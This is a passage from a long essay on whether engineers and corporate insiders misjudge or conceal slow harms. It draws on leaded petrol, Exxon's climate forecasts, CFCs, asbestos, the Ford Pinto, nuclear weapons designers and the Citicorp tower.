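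The deaths had little bearing on whether the diluted fuel was dangerous, because the men who died had handled the additive at full strength. Henderson confused the two dangers at first, telling newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause mania in people along the street. That was wrong, and it let the companies answer a claim about sudden poisoning when the more serious worry was dust.

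### The Surgeon General's conference

More than 100 people met in Washington on 20 May 1925 to discuss leaded petrol. Kettering said that alcohols and certain other fuels could also run at high compression without knocking, but that GM had not managed this with the kind of petrol that made up most of the supply. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and said it would take a car perhaps 50% further on each gallon.

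Howard said openly that health officials had only to ask whether the fuel endangered the public, whereas his companies also had to consider the nation's oil supply. He thought it would be a blunder to give up such a discovery because of fears, and that only proof of harm should stop it. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who advised the companies, promised that they would stop selling the fuel as soon as anyone showed an actual danger to the public.

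Henderson replied with a calculation. According to the conference transcript, he started from measurements of carbon monoxide in New York's streets. He knew roughly how much lead an engine would emit for each litre of carbon monoxide, so he could estimate how much lead a person would breathe in. On a busy street, he estimated about half a milligram in ten hours. The toxicologist he relied on believed that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

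Henderson reminded the conference that many painters and printers already had as much lead in their bodies as they could cope with. The exhaust would add to that lead, as with the twelve products, so half a milligram might look safe on its own but be too much for them. Ethyl could fairly say that it was not responsible for the lead already in a house painter, but a health officer had to consider the total.

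Henderson's half-milligram figure was probably too high for most people. By 1962 Kehoe put the average intake from breathing at about a thirtieth of that, although Kehoe worked for the industry and would have welcomed a low figure. Henderson was more accurate about how the problem would develop. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech he gave a month before the conference, in which he predicted that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed.

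Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, made a different prediction. She knew of no entirely safe lead trade, even where a conscientious employer kept doctors on the premises. "You may control conditions within a factory", she said, but asked how anyone would control a whole country. She urged the chemists to find a substitute. British chemists had replaced a poisonous lacquer for fighter planes in wartime, after 12 deaths.

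Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, estimated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year across the country. He was not certain that this would poison anyone, but he wanted the companies to prove that it would not before they resumed sales. Several doctors agreed. Henderson had written in a private letter that the authorities had never prohibited anything until it had killed a number of people, and that he hoped they would in future demand proof of safety first.

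### What the critics knew that the public did not

Hamilton, Henderson and Aub were outsiders, but they knew more about lead than the engineers did. The case therefore shows experts on poisoning judging a risk better than experts on engines, rather than ordinary people judging it better than experts.

Ordinary experience was misleading. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health commissioner, told the conference that his staff had interviewed 170 men who handled the additive or the fuel. Of these, 137 had spilled it on themselves or had it squirt into their faces, and most had just wiped it off. Only 16 had felt ill effects, all slight. Vaughan concluded that he had no grounds for a ban.

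Henderson expected this sort of result. He thought 999 out of 1,000 doctors would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour research group, said much the same about the workers themselves. She and a delegate from the American Federation of Labor called for a halt to sales, so the affected workers had representatives who took the right position. But Burnham's bureau got much of its information on tetraethyl lead from Henderson.

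The independent experts did not all agree with him either. According to Rosner and Markowitz, most public health professionals wanted firmer evidence of harm before a ban. Howard's side had a reasonable case on the facts of 1925, since some 300 million gallons had gone on sale and nobody could point to a motorist who had died as a result.

### The committee of 1926

Ethyl suspended sales around the time of the conference, and the Surgeon General appointed seven scientists, who had about seven months to investigate. Their staff examined 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 77 were drivers who used leaded petrol and 57 were garage or filling-station workers who handled it. The rest were examined for comparison, 57 from similar jobs without leaded petrol and 61 from factories with heavy lead dust. The scientists found signs that some men had stored a little lead, but no clear case of poisoning from the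 fuel.

In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided it was regulated. But they cautioned that they had studied few people for a short time, and that if leaded petrol became widespread, longer exposure might cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They said the investigation must not lapse and asked Congress to fund it.

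David Edsall of Harvard, one of the seven, had said at the conference that the danger was perfectly clear and only its size was in doubt. Eight months later he signed a report that allowed sales to resume. He could do so without changing his mind about the science, because the committee was now asking whether anyone had proved enough harm to justify a ban.

The committee also had faulty data from a laboratory test by Ethyl. The test had failed to find about 70% of the lead in the exhaust, and the experimenters concluded that it must have remained in the engine. Kovarik points out that the error should have been obvious. If a car burned 500 gallons a year with three grams of lead in each, about a kilogram of lead would have to build up in its engine every year. A committee member used the test to estimate how much lead people would breathe, and the estimate was far too low.

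Congress did not fund the follow-up research. Kehoe carried it out instead, at the industry's expense.

### Kehoe's threshold

Kehoe dominated American research on lead for nearly forty years. He directed a laboratory named after Kettering and was Ethyl's medical director. In 1925 he was surprised to find lead in the excreta of men with no known exposure to it, and his argument began with that observation. Edsall attributed the result to a technical fault, and Aub said that normal New Englanders had no such lead. Kehoe kept looking and continued to find it.

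He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body. He reasoned that people had always taken it in with food and water, and that the body had ways of getting rid of it. He then fed measured amounts to volunteers, or had them breathe it, sometimes for years, to see when intake overtook removal. From this work he derived a threshold of 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, below which he believed lead did no harm. Since most people were far below the threshold, he concluded that the public had nothing to fear from leaded petrol.

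Kehoe could establish that nearly everyone carried some lead, but this did not make it natural, because he had no one to study who had grown up without industrial lead. If some lead in the body is natural, the rest of his argument looks fairly sensible, since many substances are harmless in small amounts and a body that excretes a poison as fast as it arrives will not accumulate it.

Another weakness of the threshold was that Kehoe set it at the level where a doctor could see symptoms. Edsall had warned at the 1925 conference that only a minority of people exposed to lead develop recognisable poisoning, while many more suffer vague ill health that doctors overlook. A child who did slightly worse at school because of lead would have passed Kehoe's examination. In this respect, he was still testing for the sudden harm that everyone had learned from Bayway to look for, long after the question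 had become one of slow harm.

Some of the error was excusable. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* reports that researchers could not readily measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. Kehoe's certainty is harder to excuse. He assured a Senate committee in 1966 that his results were definitive, although in 1925 he had said that his own early data were not conclusive in any way.

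### Patterson's challenge and the end of leaded petrol

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, upset Kehoe's argument. He was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but lead kept getting into his samples from the air, the water and even his own hair, so he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. There he could see that other scientists had been mistaking contamination for the natural level of lead.

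In a 1965 article in *Archives of Environmental Health*, Patterson wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. He described the public as suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He argued that a threshold based on modern people could not be a safe natural limit because they were all already contaminated.

Kehoe, one of the article's reviewers, called it "an example of how wrong one can be" but recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding after he took his stand on lead. His later work on ice and ocean sediments confirmed that recent layers held far more lead than those from before the Industrial Revolution.

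Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured lead in schoolchildren's milk teeth and found that children with more lead did worse at school, even after accounting for family background. Health officials lowered the level they considered poisonous in children from 40 micrograms per decilitre in 1972 to 10 in the 1990s. The average American child under six had 16.5 in the mid-1970s, which was safe by Kehoe's threshold but counted as lead poisoning by the standard of the 1990s. Researchers now know of no safe level, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

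A gallon of petrol in 1970 contained about 2.2 grams of lead. Americans burned 89 billion gallons that year, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. That amounts to about 196,000 tonnes of lead, which is nearly a kilogram for every person in the country and about four times what Aub had warned of in 1925.

The United States removed lead from petrol partly for health reasons. In 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits, arguing that the Clean Air Act did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how hard it was to find scientists to support the proposal publicly. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but two years later the full appeals court reversed the decision and accepted that the EPA could act without proof of actual harm.

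GM also had an engineering reason to stop relying on lead. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust gases, and GM wanted to achieve them with catalytic converters. Lead ruined the platinum inside the converters, so GM designed cars that did not need lead. This supports the structural argument rather well. The engineers began to treat lead as a fault because it damaged a part they had to make work under the new law, not because they had become wiser about children's health.

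Other countries followed slowly. In July 2021, almost a century after the Dayton experiment, Algeria became the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. Some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

*Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points. That is about 2.6 points each, and nearly 6 for people born in the late 1960s. The researchers used blood tests from 1976 onwards and inferred earlier exposure from sales of leaded petrol. They then applied other studies' estimates of how much IQ falls as lead rises. The total is a modelled figure, and some of the lead came from paint and pipes. No individual could detect a loss of three points, so finding it took careful statistics.

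### Misjudgement or silence

Engineers who do not warn the public of a danger may have underrated it, or they may have judged it correctly and kept quiet. These cases can look the same from outside, and both occurred in the history of leaded petrol.

Midgley's prediction about clean streets was, as far as anyone can tell, a misjudgement, since no surviving letter shows that he expected otherwise. Kehoe's argument about natural lead looks like another. Late in life, Howard recalled that Midgley had pointed out in the early days that even Dayton's tap water contained lead, and that this had seemed to settle the matter. People remember their own motives kindly, but Howard's account fits what the men did. Kehoe also had a strong financial reason to believe his own argument. One man's career cannot show how far such a reason shaped his judgement. Researchers study this influence through the "affiliation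 effect", the difference in risk judgement between equally trained experts with different types of employer.

Some engineers judged the danger to refinery workers well. In September 1924 DuPont engineers visited the Bayway plant and found its safety precautions "grossly inadequate", as Kovarik reports from a confidential company history. Workers died there weeks later, and Standard Oil's medical representative then told the press that the company had spared no expense on safety. Neither the workers nor the public heard the engineers' opinion in time.

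The clearest example of engineers staying silent about what they knew is the claim that lead had no substitute. In April 1925 Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that would do the job. Three years earlier he had written in a technical paper that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knock, and in a memo that alcohol was the fuel of the future. During a break in the May 1925 conference, Hamilton told Kettering there were thousands of better things than lead, and he offered her twice her salary if she could name one. That September, Howard wrote to Kettering that blends with benzol, a form of benzene, were equal or superior to Ethyl's petrol in preventing knock.

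The companies had arguments for choosing lead. It was cheap, a few grams were enough, and benzene, one alternative, is also poisonous. They could have made that case openly and let others weigh the extra cost of an alternative against the risk of lead. Instead they claimed that no alternative existed, which kept that comparison out of the discussion, and the conference never examined the other options.

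Some advisers also kept their doubts private. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote privately that he was convinced there was "some hazard" and asked the recipient to keep his remarks confidential. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, supported the fuel in public and wrote an unsigned editorial in its favour. His readers did not know that he was also a consultant for Ethyl. In a private letter he agreed with a colleague that lead was undesirable, but he feared that human progress could not continue under such restrictions.

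If engineers misjudge slow harms, firms should bring in people who study lungs, rivers or children, and regulators should include those harms in the specification. If firms know about the harms but stay silent, more expertise won't help. That problem requires rules that force firms to publish what they know, and protection for employees who speak out.

### Exxon's accurate forecasts

Exxon's research on climate change is the best evidence that insiders can judge a slow harm well. Carbon dioxide comes from billions of engines and chimneys, each adding almost nothing, and most of the damage falls on people not yet born. The structural argument implies that an oil company's scientists should have been among the last to recognize the harm.

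*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares every known projection of global warming that the company's scientists recorded in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. It first compares projected warming with observed warming. It then allows for the possibility that a projection may have been wrong only because the scientists misjudged how much carbon dioxide people would emit.

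Depending on the test, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, they put warming at 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matched the forecasts of academic and government scientists. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The company's projections averaged 72%. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

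In public, the company stressed uncertainty in the science and questioned climate models. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing in 1997 that the Earth was cooler than 20 years before. ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. But if Supran and colleagues are right, the failure was in what the firm said and did, and better judgement among its scientists would not have prevented it.

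Exxon's climate projections are a strong objection to the claim that insiders underrate slow harms, though they weaken some parts of the argument more than others. Exxon paid its climate scientists to study carbon dioxide rather than design refineries, and even equipped a tanker to measure the gas. Assessing this harm was their job, and they did it about as well as anyone. Some of the projections came from outside models that Exxon's staff reproduced in their reports, so academic scientists deserve part of the credit.

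The Exxon case refutes the broader belief that a salary from an oil company is enough to blind a scientist to the harm oil does. The steps of the argument about who pays and who must prove harm still hold, because they concern what firms do with knowledge. Exxon's managers had accurate forecasts but little commercial reason to act on them.

### Other ways to be wrong

The case of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, shows that an engineer can misjudge a danger without concealing it. After his work on leaded petrol, Midgley helped to develop CFCs as coolants for refrigerators. Existing coolants could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs did not burn or poison anyone, and they hardly reacted with anything, which made them seem safe. But because they were so stable, they lasted long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight broke them up and the chlorine they released destroyed ozone.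 Scientists did not work this out until 1974. Midgley misjudged the danger, but so did every outsider at the time, and a disclosure rule could not have revealed it because nobody knew about it.

Asbestos is close to a counterexample to the claim that insiders cannot recognise slow harm. By the 1930s executives at American asbestos firms had medical evidence that the dust scarred workers' lungs, and their letters show them discussing how to keep that evidence out of print.

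The four cases can be compared, but a single word hides much variation within each firm.

| Case | Did insiders see the slow harm? | Did they tell the public what they knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Some privately suspected it; Midgley and Kehoe apparently did not | Not about the alternatives or their doubts |
| Exxon and climate | Yes, its scientists forecast it accurately | In journal articles, but company statements contradicted them |
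| CFCs before 1974 | No, and neither did outsiders | They had nothing to tell |
| Asbestos | Yes, some executives did | No |

Only one row is a plain misjudgement, and it does not favour outsiders.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

This table can't be used to estimate how often insiders are wrong. People remember leaded petrol and asbestos because they did enormous damage, while historians rarely write about additives that engineers correctly called safe.

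Suppose that companies launch 1,000 new products, their engineers call every one safe, and 20 later turn out to cause serious slow harm. The engineers were wrong about 2% of the products, but a historian who studies only the 20 harmful ones will find that they were wrong every time. Suppose also that outsiders objected to 100 of the products, including 15 of the harmful ones. The same historian will see that the outsiders foresaw 15 of the 20 disasters, but will miss their 85 false alarms.

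These numbers are invented, and the true ones are unknown, but they show that a list of disasters cannot settle which group judges risk better. The answer also depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmful product than to block a safe one. *Managing Technological Hazards* roughly estimates that there are two hazardous surprises a year worldwide, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many technologies caused no surprise. Defenders of engineers cite false alarms, such as polywater, but these also lack the total needed to calculate a rate.

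The evidence about firms' silence has a less obvious bias, because historians can compare a firm's public statements with its private ones only when its private papers become public. In the case of lead, Midgley's files became available in 1991, as Kovarik explains in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, and DuPont's confidential history survives among the papers of an antitrust suit. Companies that nobody sued may have kept their secrets or may have had none, so the well-documented firms are not a fair sample of either group.

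To find a real error rate, a researcher would have to list products when they were launched, record what insiders and outsiders expected of each, and wait to see what happened. Slow harms might not appear within the researcher's lifetime. Anyone who checked Henderson's 1925 prediction in 1960 would probably have counted it as a false alarm.

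## How professional self-image changes what engineers notice

The way companies divide up work explains why nobody had asked Midgley to study lungs, but not why he felt sure the streets would be safe. Part of the reason may have been his professional self-image, which is what members of a profession believe they are and do.

Self-image could affect an engineer's judgement in three ways. Engineers who think their job is about machines may leave health questions, such as effects on the lungs, to somebody else. Those who take pride in a product may feel that criticism of it is an attack on them. And those who believe that engineers protect the public may look for dangers and report them even when doing so hurts them. The first two would lead engineers to underrate danger, but the third could make them quicker than outsiders to find it.

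### What counts as an engineering question

In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1998) calls the narrowing that comes with expertise "microscopic vision". A microscope shows details that the naked eye cannot see, but only in a small area. Davis thinks specialists are more like people at a microscope than people with tunnel vision, who also see a small area but without seeing any extra detail. A shoemaker can learn a lot about a stranger from a glance at their shoes, but may miss the rest of the person.

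On this account, narrowed attention is part of an engineer's skill, so a firm can't remove it by hiring better engineers. But engineers can widen their attention when they have a reason to, as people can look up from a microscope. Davis used this idea to explain why Robert Lund changed his mind about launching *Challenger* after his boss asked him to think like a manager. Lund need not have been weak or wicked, because a manager's training directs attention to different things than an engineer's does.

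Davis also took part in a study of engineers and managers at ten companies, which found that the two groups usually talked until they agreed and that managers seldom simply overruled engineers on safety. This is reassuring about hazards that the engineers have noticed, but a hazard that neither group is looking for would cause no argument.

Microscopic vision is a metaphor, so the claim that training narrows what engineers attend to needs evidence. The best-known evidence comes from Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering. Her study *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) followed 326 engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and the Franklin W. Olin College of Engineering. She surveyed the students in their first year and again in their third or fourth. She surveyed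 those who took engineering jobs a third time, 18 months after graduation.

Cech tracked four beliefs. She asked students how important three things were to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth, which she called social consciousness, combined their answers about how much they personally cared about improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding, and helping people in need.

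All four measures declined. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier analysis of 245 students from the same project who all stayed in engineering, reports the size of the decline. The three career questions used a scale from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important). The social consciousness scores come from separate questions, so they are not comparable with the others.

| Belief | Average in first year | Average in third or fourth year | Change |
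|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| Social consciousness | 2.90 | 2.72 | −0.18 |

The students hardly changed their minds about professional ethics, but they lost interest, mainly in how people use machines and in the consequences of technology. This is roughly what we would expect from microscopic vision, since the students still valued ethics but now saw less of the world as relevant to their work. They had not become indifferent, however, because even the lowest of the three career averages was above the midpoint of the scale.

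In a 2014 NSPE interview, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, Cech recounted a story from a computer scientist whose laboratory was designing software to help autistic children learn to read facial expressions. Some visiting high school students could not get it to work, and one of them correctly said, "It doesn't work on black people." Everyone in the laboratory was white, and none of them had thought to try it on anyone with darker skin. The students found the fault within minutes, though they knew far less about the software than its designers did.

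Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement" that rests on three beliefs. Engineers learn to keep politics and culture out of technical work. They treat technical and social skills as separate, and value the technical ones more. They also tend to believe that talent and effort determine who succeeds, which makes other people's disadvantages seem outside an engineer's concern. Her survey did not measure these beliefs, so they are her explanation of the decline rather than a finding.

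The main objection to the study is that Cech surveyed only engineering students, so she could not tell whether students of history or chemistry lose interest in society just as fast. New students may give idealistic answers whatever they study. The engineering students also began with career averages above 4.2 out of 5, which left their scores much more room to fall than to rise.

Another possible explanation is that the most socially motivated students leave engineering, as the title of a later paper, *Disengaging or Disappearing*, suggests. Their leaving may well affect who becomes an engineer, but it cannot account for the figures in the table, because Cech compared the same people over time and left out those who had quit.

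Cech also claimed that engineering programmes caused the decline by neglecting ethics and policy. Her figures support this only in part. Students who thought their programme stressed these subjects in their first year tended to score higher later, but they may have been more interested in ethics to begin with and so more likely to notice it in their courses. When Cech analysed how much each student changed, the programme's emphasis predicted the decline in concern about the consequences of technology. It had almost no relation to the largest decline, in interest in how people use machines, so that decline must have another explanation.

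Whatever the cause, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* reports that the concern did not return once the students took engineering jobs. Students' beliefs varied little across the four colleges, despite the colleges' very different histories and missions. However, about 55% of the sample attended MIT, so it was hardly typical of American engineering students. Cech told NSPE that the sample was too small for the study to be conclusive.

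She later worked with the engineering educator Cynthia Finelli on *Learning to Prioritize the Public Good* (2024), a survey of practising engineers in the United States. Engineers who had learned about their duty to the public in engineering classes were more likely to understand it and to say they had acted on a concern. Training at work or through professional societies seemed to make less difference. The survey relied on engineers' own reports at a single point in time, and people who care about the public may simply remember such classes better. If the link is real, colleges can widen what engineers notice as well as narrow it.

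### Ford's recall coordinator and the Pinto fires

Courses in engineering ethics often prepare students to resist a manager who wants to do something dangerous. Lynch and Kline (2000) argue in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* that this overlooks the difficulty of recognising the danger in the first place, since dangers often grow out of routine decisions that nobody thinks of as ethical.

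Dennis Gioia described such a routine from his own experience at Ford, which he joined in 1972 with degrees in engineering science and business. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and criticised business conduct in class, and he told his friends that he could change a company better from within. A year later Ford made him its field recall coordinator, who tracked reports of faults and made the first recommendation on whether to recall a car. Gioia (2013), in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, a reprint of a 1992 article, tries to explain why he did not recommend recalling the Pinto.

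The Pinto was a small car that Ford had developed in about 25 months, compared with an industry average of 43. Ford wanted it to cost no more than $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. Its fuel tank sat between the rear bumper and the rear axle, and in a rear-end collision, studs on the axle housing could puncture the tank. Ford had crash-tested 11 of the cars at about 31 miles per hour. Eight suffered potentially catastrophic ruptures, and the other three had all been modified to protect the tank. Gioia did not know about these tests when he took the job.

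He inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety. He also had files on many other faults that might need a recall. Ford's lawyers did not allow him to call a fault a "problem" in public, so he wrote "condition". With so many cases to handle, he picked out the serious ones by looking for a large number of reports or a cause he could trace directly to a part.

The Pinto reports had neither. A few cars had burned after collisions at apparently low speed, and one report came with photographs of a Pinto in which several people had died. The photographs disturbed Gioia, but he filed them without marking the case as special. He later said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Penn State’s Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company* that he was used to seeing 25 to 50 reports before he recommended a recall. The Pinto file never had more than five. If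 five reports represented about a year's worth, the file would have taken roughly another four years to reach 25, regardless of how severe the burns were.

He then saw a burned Pinto at a depot where Ford inspected failed parts, which some of the staff called the "Chamber of Horrors". He felt immediate revulsion and put the case forward for review. His colleagues, who had not seen the car, wondered why he had bothered. They asked for evidence of a defect, and he had little to offer. Everyone, including him, voted against a recall.

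The crash-test results reached Gioia's office later. The staff compared the Pinto with other small cars and found that the others also did badly, and that the Pinto was "merely the worst of a bad lot". By his account, Gioia again voted against a recall. In effect, the office was asking whether the Pinto was much worse than its competitors, and by that standard no car would need a recall if every manufacturer's cars had the same weakness.

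Gioia explains his conduct with the idea of a script, a mental routine for recognising a situation and responding to it. He had learned to recognise a typical recall case. When a report did not match, he dismissed it without really thinking about it, as he had dismissed hundreds of others. The script left out ethics. It also left out emotion, because he had stopped waking at night to worry about drivers and had come to think that feelings got in the way of the job. Both before he joined Ford and after he left, he thought the company had a moral obligation to recall cars like the Pinto, but he remembers seeing no moral issue at all while he worked there.

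He owned a Pinto throughout this period and later sold it to his sister, which he would hardly have done if he had privately thought the car was a firetrap. This is good evidence that he misjudged the danger rather than concealed it, a distinction that also matters in the history of leaded petrol.

The script explains the first vote better than the second. Five reports among thousands of cars were weak evidence, and a coordinator with limited time could reasonably have put the file aside. By the second vote, Gioia knew that the tank ruptured and why. He and his colleagues decided that this danger did not count as a defect, a judgement about acceptable risk that inattention alone can't explain.

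His accounts of this part of the story conflict. In the article he says that he joined his colleagues in voting against a recall after the crash data arrived. In 2016 he told Corporate Crime Reporter that the second vote had favoured a recall, and that Ford's executives rejected it because competing cars were no better. He also said that the Pinto was not the worst of the small cars, which contradicts the article. He gave both accounts long after the events, and it is hard to know which to trust.

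Another difficulty is that the article mixes what Gioia saw at Ford with what he read afterwards. It gives Ford's cost-benefit calculation as perhaps the most controversial reason for not changing the tank: an $11 part for 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million, whereas preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned cars was valued at only about $49.5 million. Gioia never saw the memo containing this calculation while he was at Ford. In 2016 he pointed out that it dated from late 1973, about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot explain the original design.

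In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) used original documents and interviews rather than relying on one person's memory. They argued that nobody at Ford ever decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto was the routine outcome of separate parts of the company each doing its own work. This fits Gioia's description of his office, though it also means that his self-image was a small part of what went wrong.

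Outsiders finally got Ford to act. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* accused the company of knowingly selling firetraps, and Ford recalled the cars the following year after federal investigators found them defective. The journalist was right about the tank but greatly overstated the number of victims. The magazine claimed at least 500 burn deaths, while the investigators counted 27. Gioia thought the claim was sensational, since he would have known about so many deaths.

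### When criticism feels like a threat

Gioia recalls that new safety rules, foreign competition and an oil crisis made people at Ford feel under siege. They thought of themselves as "we" and of everyone who demanded changes as "them". He had joined as one of "them", and he wondered which side he was now on. Later, when the press attacked the Pinto, people inside the company called the coverage hysterical and a crusade. People who feel under siege may reject a warning because of who gives it.

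The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied a workplace that faced much more moral criticism. In the late 1980s he did fieldwork in Livermore, California, where scientists and engineers at a federal laboratory designed nuclear weapons. He had campaigned against such weapons and half expected to meet hawks. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996) he reports that many of the designers were liberals, some had opposed the Vietnam War, and many went to church.

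The nuclear weapons scientists Gusterson studied regarded the moral question as settled. They believed that the weapons existed to prevent a war, and that improving them therefore protected people. New recruits learned this view gradually, along with the rules of secrecy, which limited whom they could talk to about their work. They also took part in nuclear tests, which could require years of preparation. Gusterson argues that the tests worked somewhat like rituals. Each time a device exploded as its designers had predicted, they felt more certain that human beings could control such weapons.

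A successful test is good evidence about the device but much weaker evidence about whether deterrence will prevent a war, which also depends on political leaders, false alarms and luck. If Gusterson is right, the designers' confidence about their devices spread to the question of whether deterrence would work, which they could not answer. Midgley's confidence about the effects of leaded fuel on engines had spread in the same way to its effects on lungs.

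Gusterson found that weapons scientists and protesters had both learned their feelings about nuclear weapons. The scientists learned to treat the danger as remote, while the protesters practised imagining the effects of a nuclear explosion until the danger seemed close. He therefore disagreed with the common criticism that the scientists were in denial about the horror of their work. How afraid either group feels is not a measure of the chance of nuclear war.

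Gusterson's evidence has limits. He studied only one laboratory, in the last years of the Cold War, and he had no security clearance, so he could not watch the designers at their secret work. People who are horrified by nuclear weapons seldom apply to build them, so it is hard to separate the laboratory's influence from the views recruits already held.

Psychologists have run experiments on a related idea, which the law professor Dan Kahan calls "identity-protective cognition", the tendency to weigh evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a group. A person's opinion about gun laws has almost no effect on the laws, but that person may lose friends by holding an opinion they reject. People can therefore benefit from accepting evidence that supports their friends' views and examining other evidence more closely.

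In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small arithmetic problem. Some participants read about a skin cream trial in which 223 of the patients who used the cream improved and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who did not use it improved and 21 got worse. These figures suggest that the cream does harm, because 25% of the users got worse, compared with 16% of the others. The cream can still look effective at first glance because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers in a story about cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers switched the column headings for half of each group, which reversed the correct answer.

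People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, but politics made a large difference on the gun problem. Participants with low numerical ability were about 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their political side than when it contradicted it. Among the most numerate, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, accepting a first impression that suits them and doing the arithmetic when it does not.

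The part of the finding that most concerns engineers, that people who are good with numbers are more prone to politically motivated reasoning, has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested it on a large sample drawn to represent the US population and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The simpler finding, that people handle figures better when the figures support their side, has better evidence behind it, though its cause is disputed. Someone who already has good reasons to think that a ban fails may sensibly check data more carefully when they suggest that it works. An engineer who doubts a report that contradicts twenty years of experience may be doing the same.

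The participants were also members of the public thinking about politics, not engineers thinking about their own products. The nearest thing to direct evidence about engineers here is a remark by Gioia, who told Corporate Crime Reporter that his colleagues saw him as the "bleeding heart liberal" who would vote to recall anything, and that he had to maintain his credibility. He had a reason to avoid pressing a weak case, since doing so might reduce his influence over the next one.

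The pressure on Gioia came from what his colleagues respected. In an office that admired people for catching dangerous cars early, the same wish for credibility would have pushed him to argue for a recall. Identity-protective cognition can therefore lead engineers either to defend their products or to question them, depending on what earns them respect.

### LeMessurier and the Citicorp tower

William LeMessurier had much to lose by admitting a mistake. He was the structural engineer of the 59-storey Citicorp tower, which opened in New York in 1977. A church occupied one corner of the site, so he raised the tower on tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. Large V-shaped braces carried the loads to the columns. Most of what the public knows about what happened next comes from Joe Morgenstern's 1995 *New Yorker* article, *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis*.

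In June 1978 a student phoned LeMessurier and said a professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. LeMessurier defended the design, but the conversation led him to check it for diagonal winds. The building code required him to consider only winds blowing straight at a face. He found that a diagonal wind increased the load on some braces by 40%.

The extra wind load would have mattered less if the builders had welded the joints in the braces, as LeMessurier had originally intended. He had recently learned that they had used bolts, which were cheaper, and that his own office had approved the change. At the joints, the building's weight presses the steel together and offsets much of the wind's pull, so the bolts have to hold only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with a force of 75, the bolts must hold 25. If the pull rises by 40%, to 140,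 they must hold 65, which is 160% more. LeMessurier calculated an increase of that size.

After consulting a wind-tunnel expert, he estimated that a storm strong enough to break the tower's weakest joint would hit New York about once every 16 years, assuming a power cut had disabled the heavy moving block near the top that reduced sway. That put the chance of such a storm within ten years at nearly one in two. With the block working, he estimated the interval at about 55 years.

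He told Morgenstern that he had considered silence and even suicide before he decided to speak. At the end of July he began informing the architect's lawyer, the insurers and then Citicorp's executives, and he proposed a repair. From August, workers welded steel plates over more than 200 joints at night, after the office staff had left. Weather forecasters watched for storms, and the authorities drew up a plan to evacuate the surrounding streets. A hurricane approached in early September but turned out to sea, and the welders finished in October.

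When LeMessurier later used the story in his teaching, he told students, "You have a social obligation" in return for the licence and respect that engineers receive. The American Society of Civil Engineers had adopted its duty to the public two years before he found the fault. His conduct suggests that an engineer who takes such a duty seriously may search for a danger that no outsider could have found and then tell people who can remove it.

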